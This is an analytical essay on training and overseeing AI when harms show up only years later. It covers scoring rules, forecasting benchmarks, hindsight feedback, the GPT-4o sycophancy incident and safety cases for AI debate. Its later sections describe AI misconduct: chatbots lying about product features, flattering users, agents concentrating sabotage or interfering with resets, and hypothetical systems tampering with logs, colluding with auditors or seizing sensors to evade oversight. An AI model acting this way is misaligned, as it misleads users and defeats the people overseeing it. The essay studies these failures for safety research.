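A judge who can't follow the reasoning behind a forecast can still look at the forecaster's record, as long as enough earlier forecasts have come due. The lake plan involves three claims, which differ in when anyone can check them:

- If the agency releases the altered fish, next year's catch will rise by at least a quarter. The agency will know in a year.
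- If it releases them, algae will choke the lake by year fifteen. The agency will find out, but long after training has ended.
- If it had restocked with ordinary fish instead, the lake would still have been healthy in year fifteen. Once the agency has released the altered fish, nobody will ever find out. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had someone acted differently.

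### Grading a probability

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define the most common one, the Brier score, as

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

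The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and says f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the one before it is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of a larger catch expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. The logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano used in their debates is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty.

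One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who exaggerates to 90% will score better than an honest one whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. The honest forecaster's advantage shows only in the average over many questions. A trainer could score enough one-year forecasts about catches to detect it, but not enough fifteen-year ones.

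### The action nobody took

Choosing between two plans requires a forecast for each, but only the forecast for the chosen plan can be checked against what happens. Suppose two advisers give the agency these figures, and the agency follows Alice's advice and restocks the lake, which then stays healthy.

| Adviser | Chance of collapse with altered fish | Chance of collapse with restocking | Advice | Brier score |
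|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60% | 5% | Restock | 0.0025 |
| Bob | 1% | 5% | Release the altered fish | 0.0025 |

The advisers receive equal scores, although they disagreed completely about the altered fish. Alice's score would also have been the same if she had said 99% instead of 60%. An adviser who favours restocking for some other reason can therefore exaggerate the danger of every alternative without lowering their score, even under a proper scoring rule.

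The agency could restore the advisers' incentive to be honest about both plans by sometimes choosing at random. For example, it could release the altered fish in one randomly chosen lake out of ten and give those results more weight to make up for their rarity. But it would then have to release the fish in lakes where it expects them to do harm, and it would still see the result of only one plan in each lake.

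In a computer game, researchers can see what happens both with and without an action. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a forecasting test built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. The researchers save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as giving a civilization 500 extra gold, and play on. They can then score a forecast about the altered game against what happens in it. They describe their first trials of this as demonstrations, so the trials don't yet establish how well AI systems judge the effects of actions.

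Models have also struggled with conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

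### AI forecasting in 2026

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, a bot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer 2026 Cup as of 20 August. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that bots finished first and second, and that no AI system had won the contest before.

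Metaculus also runs FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

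These contests cover short periods. Metaculus (2026) adds new questions to the Cup each week, and the fall season lasts about four months. The summer FutureEval questions ran from May to August. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives a similar result for a third test. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. On some questions, the AI systems could also see the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* finds that 442 of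 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would therefore have been a good strategy, but no such price exists for what happens to a lake in year fifteen.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what they can establish. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is correct in the case of the lake.

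Short questions are also the easiest to train on. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used news articles to write about 52,000 questions about events that had already happened but that the model probably hadn't read about. The model gave an answer and its probability q of being right, and the reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score:

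- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong one

After training, their eight-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger ones. To train on fifteen-year forecasts in the same way, a developer would need a model whose training data included nothing written in the last fifteen years.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

Nobody can yet score a fifteen-year forecast by a current model, but researchers can score forecasts about a game of Freeciv by playing it out. In Lee, Merrill and Karger's test, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions about events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on events 210 turns ahead. The score at 210 turns, the longest range, was slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The models had almost no trouble with questions about the current state of the game, so they weren't simply misreading the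 reports.

More capable models can even be worse at long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of values instead of a yes or no, such as an amount of gold that a civilization has only a 10% chance of exceeding. At 30 turns, more capable models tended to make better forecasts (a correlation of 0.67 across models). At 210 turns, they tended to make worse ones (−0.42). The pattern was similar in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for those twenty weeks ahead.

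Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to growth that speeds up and then suddenly stops. The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it further, so the top of their forecast range was far too high when growth stopped. Better models made worse forecasts in simulated epidemics, but better ones in a comparison where growth was steady before a similar drop. Catches that rise faster each year until the lake collapses would resemble the epidemics, the more dangerous case.

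The problem didn't show up on yes-or-no questions, where more capable models did better, partly because the Brier score can't exceed 1. A forecaster who is sure that a number will pass 100 gets the same penalty whether they expected 110 or 110 million. A developer who chose a forecasting assistant by its results on yes-or-no questions might pick one that makes larger errors when asked how much algae to expect.

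Knowing the relevant facts did not always improve the models' forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stop the rise but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. An opponent in a debate could emphasize the possible reform, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give it. For COVID-19 cases, telling the models what they were forecasting did fix the problem. Many of the tests also limited how long models could reason, though in the game, models that reasoned at their default settings showed the same pattern more strongly. The best models of late 2026 are more capable than those tested and may behave differently.

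Records of human forecasts cover longer periods. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests expertise can help over decades on some subjects, though both of these change rarely, so past rates are a useful guide. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed earlier forecasts of ten or more years and found little evidence on whether long-range forecasting is feasible. The forecasts were often too vague to check and rarely included probabilities.

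Past rates are a poor guide to something new. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasting methods that work well elsewhere fail for AI progress. Past rates may also be a poor guide to the effects of releasing a fish that nobody has released before.

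### Eight weeks of argument about 2100

Debate experiments have used questions with known answers, so the closest test of arguing about a distant outcome comes from a project without AI debaters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, writing forecasts and talking online and by video.

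| Group | Members | Median hours | Starting estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 11 AI experts | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The estimates are medians. The concerned group moved by five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

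The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned what would happen after 2030.

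Part of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing (30% and 40%). The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

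A judge who wanted to split the difference between the two final estimates would have to choose between common methods that give very different answers. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. In the discussion of the results, one reader claimed that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent records. This assumes that short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, since the superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolved much sooner. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much anyone should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

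The project is only weak evidence against AI debate, because AI debate aims to inform a judge and doesn't need the debaters to agree. The participants also weren't competing for a verdict, and most had held their views for some time. But the project does show that informed people can argue for many hours and still disagree nearly as much as before when no observation can settle the question soon.

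### Checking forecasts against each other

A judge can spot some errors before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the lake will collapse by year ten and a 30% chance that it will collapse by year fifteen, at least one figure must be wrong. Lee, Yang and colleagues describe tests with ten consistency rules, including one that requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 100%.

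Correcting an inconsistency can improve a score whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of collapse and a 50% chance of no collapse, which leaves 20% unaccounted for. Adding ten points to each gives 40% and 60%. Adding up the Brier scores of both forecasts gives:

| Outcome | Total with 30% and 50% | Total with 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| No collapse | 0.34 | 0.32 |

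So the judge can know today that the second pair is better without knowing anything about lakes. Checks of this kind seem to help in practice. A winner of a Metaculus bot contest improved its forecasts by asking about related events at the same time, such as growth in winter and summer when the question was about the fall. Chandak and colleagues found that training on short questions also made models' long-term predictions more consistent.

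But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone can pass the test by giving the lake a 1% chance of collapse and a 99% chance of survival, or the reverse. A debater who learns that judges look for contradictions can build a consistent false story, and rewarding consistency alone would give the debater no reason to prefer a true one.

### Early signs of a late outcome

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. The agency might count the tiny animals in year two instead of waiting for the algae. Suppose it puts the chance of collapse at 30% and knows that the count falls by year two in 80% of lakes that later collapse and in 40% of lakes that don't. If the count falls, the chance of collapse rises to about 46%. If the count holds steady, the chance drops to 12.5%. Either result arrives early enough to affect the next round of training.

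The agency can learn the 80% and the 40% only from lakes whose later history it knows, and those figures may not apply to a new fish. A surrogate is fully reliable only if the action affects the later outcome entirely through what the surrogate measures. If the altered fish also carry a parasite, the tiny animals could thrive while the fishery collapses.

This failure occurred in medicine when doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991) tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, and found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. From heartbeat readings alone, doctors would have continued to think the drugs were working.

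A surrogate is also a proxy, so rewarding a planning system for a high count in year two encourages reward hacking. In a debate, a critic could point out ways a collapse could happen that the surrogate does not capture.

### Borrowing other forecasters' answers

Developers could also score a forecast by how close it is to the predictions of people they trust. This gives an immediate grade but rewards imitation. If ecologists on average say there is a 10% chance of collapse, a critic with good reasons for saying 40% gets a penalty of (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, while one who repeats the 10% gets none. The grade also depends on which experts are chosen. In the dispute about AI risk, a forecast of 20% would score perfectly if it were compared with the concerned group's forecast and poorly if it were compared with the sceptics'.

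*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows what such scoring would lose. The study compared language models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions with known outcomes. The best model's average Brier score was about 25% worse than the outside forecasts' score. Yet combining the models with those forecasts improved the outside forecasts' score by 3.35%, because the models sometimes disagreed with them in useful ways. When the models saw the outside forecast first, the useful information they added fell by about half. Training a model to match the experts would probably remove even more of that information.

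Their method learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each source. Until it has at least 150 resolved questions, it returns the outside forecast. An agency with no resolved fifteen-year forecasts about altered fish would therefore get back the ecologists' original forecast.

### Learning from past cases

Past cases can provide real outcomes, but they can mislead about causes. Suppose agencies released a similar fish into 100 lakes and left another 100 alone, and that they mostly chose polluted lakes for the release because those needed help.

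| Lakes | Fish released | Collapsed | Left alone | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Clean | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

Of the lakes with the fish, 42% collapsed, compared with 18% of the others. A forecaster would be right to expect more collapses where agencies had released the fish. But the fish made no difference, since half of the polluted lakes and a tenth of the clean ones collapsed with or without them. A dishonest debater could quote both percentages accurately, and an honest opponent would need to know about the pollution to explain the difference.

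One possible remedy, which Alexander describes, is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method still fails if nobody thought to record the condition that matters.

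Choosing lakes at random for the release would remove this problem, since pollution and everything else would tend to balance out between the two groups of lakes. The comparison would show the fish's average effect, but not what would have happened to any one lake. An agency that wants to know the effects in year fifteen, however, needs a trial that began at least fifteen years ago. For a new kind of fish, the judge would have to decide whether an older fish is similar enough for its trial to count, and the debaters could disagree about that too.

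Researchers could use the Freeciv method to test debate on such questions. Two AI systems could argue over which of two actions would leave a civilization better off at turn 270, and a judge could choose one. The researchers could then play out both versions many times, because luck affects the result, and score the judge's choice. This would measure whether debate helps a judge compare futures when the game's rules stay fixed. An agency would still need reason to think that a judge who does well in the game would also do well with a real lake.

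## Harms that appear only after deployment

When nobody can check a forecast in advance, a developer can still release a system, watch what happens and correct it. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem within days, but some harms from chatbots take much longer to appear.

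### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, scoring answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

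Before release, the update generally did well on tests of its behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. A small group of users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against good scores and happy users, and it chose to release the update.

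The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

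OpenAI then said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

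### What an assisted evaluator could have caught

A critic could probably have exposed the flattery before release. A judge can see that the answer about the cafe is bad from that exchange alone. A critic could have collected a hundred such answers from test conversations and compared them with the old model's, which would have given OpenAI stronger evidence than a few testers' unease. An assistant trained to flag unjustified praise would also have worked, because people can check its flags in seconds. But someone would first have had to ask for that assistant, and sycophancy was not on the list of things to test.

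The choice of judge would also have mattered. The update's problems came partly from treating users' approval as the measure of a good answer. A debate judged by those same users could have rewarded the same answers, because a critic who points out flattery to the person being flattered may lose.

Slower harms would have been much harder to catch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases suggest that some harms develop over weeks and affect a small share of users. They are not evidence about the April update in particular, which was live for only a few days, and they do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

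A short trial can easily miss a rare harm. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, if a developer gave an old and a new model to 10,000 people each, about seven people in each group would show such signs. If the new model doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. An assistant that read every transcript might recognise a dangerous conversation without a statistical comparison, but only if the trial lasted long enough for the conversation to become dangerous.

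### Harms that build up over many conversations

Some harms don't show up in any single reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

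Tests of single conversations could miss harms that build up over many conversations. Suppose each conversation lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A study of single conversations would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effects add up, the gap after 200 conversations is 20 points, and a few dozen people would be enough to detect it.

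However, small effects may not simply add up. Anderson and colleagues note that people get used to things, so a short-term gain in wellbeing may not last, and some harms might fade in the same way. If a tenth of the accumulated effect wore off before each new conversation, the gap would level off at about one point, and a study would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to detect it.

The evidence that people grow dependent on chatbots over time is suggestive but mixed in quality. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and co-authors in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit. They also cite families' accounts of weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, but these accounts have no comparison group. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used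 ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

Anderson and colleagues propose three ways to bring later effects into training, which differ in cost:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as offering emotional support without endorsing a doubtful belief.
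- Train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part, and use the prediction as a reward.
- Wait for the outcomes, then compare whole histories and prefer those that ended in less regret or more clarity.

The cheaper methods give feedback sooner, but developers would have to check them against real outcomes first. If the outcome is regret a month later, a developer could follow a few thousand volunteers, learn which early signs predict regret, and use the result in the next model. Developers can't do this for damage to a lake that appears after fifteen years, because the result would come too late for the next model.

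Assistants could also help by reading months of one person's conversations and pointing out patterns. This may be difficult for current methods because summaries can leave out the minor hints that make up a pattern. A Stanford psychiatrist who tested GPT-5, the less flattering successor to GPT-4o, told the *New York Times* that it recognised mental health problems better but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

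### Judging advice after seeing the result

Hindsight feedback is a judgment given after the evaluator has seen an action's later effects, or a simulation of them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) used it to train chatbots that give advice. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making that person too optimistic.

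Their main test was an online shop:

1. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest one that has it.
2. The shop offers three products. The chatbot can see their features, but the customer has to ask.
3. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one product or none.
4. In ordinary RLHF, the customer now judges the service. In the hindsight version, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the required feature.

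The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the results. It compared the service of two shops at a time, and the researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice. They also tested chatbots that recommend restaurants and online courses.

The researchers scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores about 0.77.

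The chatbot learned to mislead when it was trained on immediate feedback. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7B, a small model, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 while the true benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that products had features they lacked, while the one trained on hindsight feedback was more often honest about them.

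Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person completed one shopping scenario, rated the service, learned the result and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the result (1–5) | Rating after the result (1–5) | True benefit | Regret |
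|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned the results. A trial that collected only immediate ratings, as many do, would have slightly favoured the chatbot that left most of its buyers with regrets.

### What the simulator has to know

In theory, hindsight feedback helps because it separates the chatbot's advice from the prediction of what follows. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator's rating depends on beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced. In the hindsight version, a simulator predicts the results of the customer's choice without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can affect what the customer buys but cannot bias the prediction of how that purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the chatbot's own underlying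 model runs the simulation and makes mistakes, because the mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. When the small Llama-2-7B model simulated the results itself, the true benefit was still 0.12.

They also prove a bound on how much the evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the rewards beyond step N can change the comparison by at most

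γ^(N + 1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a year, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and each year's reward is between 0 and 1. The total discounted reward is then at most 20. An evaluator who sees one year ahead could miss about 18 of that, and one who sees fifteen years ahead could still miss about 9. This bound on the missed reward shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but it depends on the outcomes shown to the evaluator being correct.

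The shop was easy to simulate because the result was whether a product had a feature the researchers had written into its description. A simulator for the lake would have to predict how an ecosystem responds to a new fish. Keeping the planner's arguments out of the simulation would stop the planner from overselling the altered fish, but the simulation must still include the plan itself. Suppose 10 of 100 plans would ruin the lake, and the simulator misses two of them. If those two have the largest early catches, evaluators will rank them first, and training will push the planner towards whatever the simulator gets wrong. Debate could help by giving a critic a reason to challenge the simulation, but the judge would still be unable to verify either side's claims about year twelve.

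Even an accurate simulation of a choice's consequences can leave out what the alternatives would have led to. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and learned that its racks were adjustable, but not that the cheaper model's were too. Similarly, an agency that restocks its lake never sees what the altered fish would have done. In some tests, the researchers showed the evaluator full information about all the products, which removes the problem when there are only three dishwashers to compare. Doing the same for the lake would require simulating every serious alternative.

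### A safety case that tolerates mistakes

Another approach is to accept that some mistakes will get through and limit the damage they can do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues take this approach in their 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results.

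The argument of Buhl and colleagues has four claims:

1. Training by debate has brought the agent close to the best possible play. This depends on the exploration guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small after release, because debates continue to judge the agent's work and developers keep retraining it.
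4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Much of the protection comes from the setting. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper's accuracy several times, and the paper must pass every time.

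Buhl and colleagues also limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgments. They expect people to have fewer systematic biases on the remaining questions. This would rule out asking whether the lake plan is a good policy, since the answer depends on how to weigh a larger catch now against a risk to later generations. How many tonnes of algae will grow is an empirical question, but it isn't about AI research, and the long wait for the answer would make the fourth claim hard to support.

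### The low-stakes condition

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of low stakes from earlier work by Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if

ρ × k

is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the most that any single decision can lose, and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The product is roughly how much a faulty system can destroy before its developers correct it.

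For example, suppose a system makes 1,000 purchasing decisions a day and each can lose at most £100. If developers retrain it daily, it makes k = 1,000 decisions between retrainings and could lose up to £100,000, which a large company could probably absorb.

Now suppose the decisions contain a fault that shows only after five years. Developers can't correct it even by retraining the system every night, because the verdicts they train on don't reflect it. After 1,825 days, £182.5 million is at risk, assuming the worst case in which every decision loses the full £100. This figure is an inference from the condition, and Buhl and colleagues don't calculate it themselves. Their k measures the wait before retraining, whereas this example counts the wait before anyone learns what to correct. The longer wait seems the right one to count for delayed harms, because retraining can only remove a fault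 that shows up in the training signal.

Debate could reduce the amount at risk by exposing the fault sooner. If a critic persuaded the judge of the fault after ten days, £1 million would be at risk. Even a short delay can cover many decisions. For example, OpenAI took only about three days to begin rolling back its GPT-4o update, but it had 500 million weekly users at the time. The lake fails the condition for a different reason, because a single decision can destroy the whole fishery and retraining will not bring it back.

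### Errors that add up

The fourth claim also depends on errors staying separate. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run has one bad action on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Over twenty runs, the average total is 20, and the chance of at least ten is more than 99%. The resets are meant to stop the agent from combining errors across runs.

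An agent that wanted to do harm would not make its errors independently. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth while still averaging one per run. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error does, but limiting the average number of errors does not by itself prevent an agent from concentrating them in one run. They also name slow sabotage, in which an agent spreads misleading but technically true statements over a long period, as a possible gap. They suggest resets and measures to prevent suspicious correlations between outputs, but acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

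The low-stakes condition will probably fail for the most dangerous systems, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They have two main ideas for high-stakes settings:

- **Check before acting.** The system could propose many candidate actions, and debate could judge them before any is carried out. Training would then continue on proposals instead of on actions that have already done damage.
- **Extend the evidence from training.** Proving that a model isn't holding back in training may require a way to find the situations in which it would behave differently. The same method might produce training data that resembles deployment closely enough to prevent surprises there.

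They also think people may make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would do little harm. They are far from confident in any of this. Checking before acting would stop an agent from deleting a database, because a judge can recognise the danger from the proposal. It would help less with the lake, where a judge who overlooks the algae will approve the proposal. The hope about severe errors also seems weakest for slow harms, since the collapse of the fishery is both the worst consequence of the plan and the hardest to foresee.

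### Judging outcomes over longer periods

A developer who finds a harm late can still penalise it, so that later systems avoid it. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction is a modest version of this. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines what might happen if a whole society did the same. People in the story keep extending the judging period as they repair one failure after another, though the story does not discuss longer periods as a separate proposal.

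In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and weapons, and their work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate except by results. Early systems exploit this. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. People respond by penalising fraud whenever they discover it, even much later. This works, and the systems learn to make sure "nothing looks fishy next year".

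People then add more sensors, more auditors and auditors of the auditors. They also train AI watchdogs to warn them of hidden dangers. At first, the watchdogs explain real threats and people act on them. As the world grows more complicated, people can no longer tell true warnings from false ones, because a system trained to find frightening stories always finds some. Sceptical auditors always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people can understand. Eventually, the systems seize the sensors and the training data, while every report still looks perfect.

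Christiano says that in this story alignment is harder, society copes better, and the outcome is worse than he expects. The story is not evidence that events will go this way. The part most relevant to debate is the failure of the watchdogs, who resemble critics before a judge who has lost the truth advantage. Penalising harms that are discovered late does not require such a judge at first, but it covers only harms that someone eventually discovers.

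*Mechanism 1*, a comment in an online discussion of AI risk, gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a coding system on what happens in the first hour after its code goes live. The system may learn to tamper with logs or user reports to make that hour look good. The company finds some of this tampering months later and trains against it. The system could then learn to stop tampering, or it could learn to tamper only in ways the company won't catch later. Both behaviors earn the same reward, but the second produces a system that plans further ahead to avoid detection.

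Selection could have the same effect even if the systems learned nothing new. In the comment's example, 95% of systems pursue only short-term results and 5% have long-term goals. The short-term systems tamper whenever doing so brings an immediate benefit, so the company catches and removes them. The remaining systems behave well during the trial because they are waiting for a better opportunity.

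In the discussion, a reader objected that this requires almost perfect concealment, since some tampering would come to light and companies would have strong reasons to fix anything that cost them money. The reply was that tampering would probably cause visible trouble, but that a company can usually train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, and may do so without learning whether the system has become honest or just more careful about hiding its tampering. The disagreement is partly about how often companies would accept this easy fix, which nobody can settle by argument alone.

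The GPT-4o case is a small real-world example of a longer-term measure failing. Daily return rates take longer to observe than a thumbs-up, but they also made the sycophantic update look better. Someone who depends on a chatbot may return daily for months and report high satisfaction throughout. Waiting longer helps only if the later measure better reflects what people want.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training rewards the system only for its current step, so it gains nothing by setting up a higher reward later. An overseer sets the reward by judging where the step is likely to lead. In three sets of small experiments, including one in which an agent could tamper with a sensor, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning caused, even though the overseer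 could not detect the hacking.

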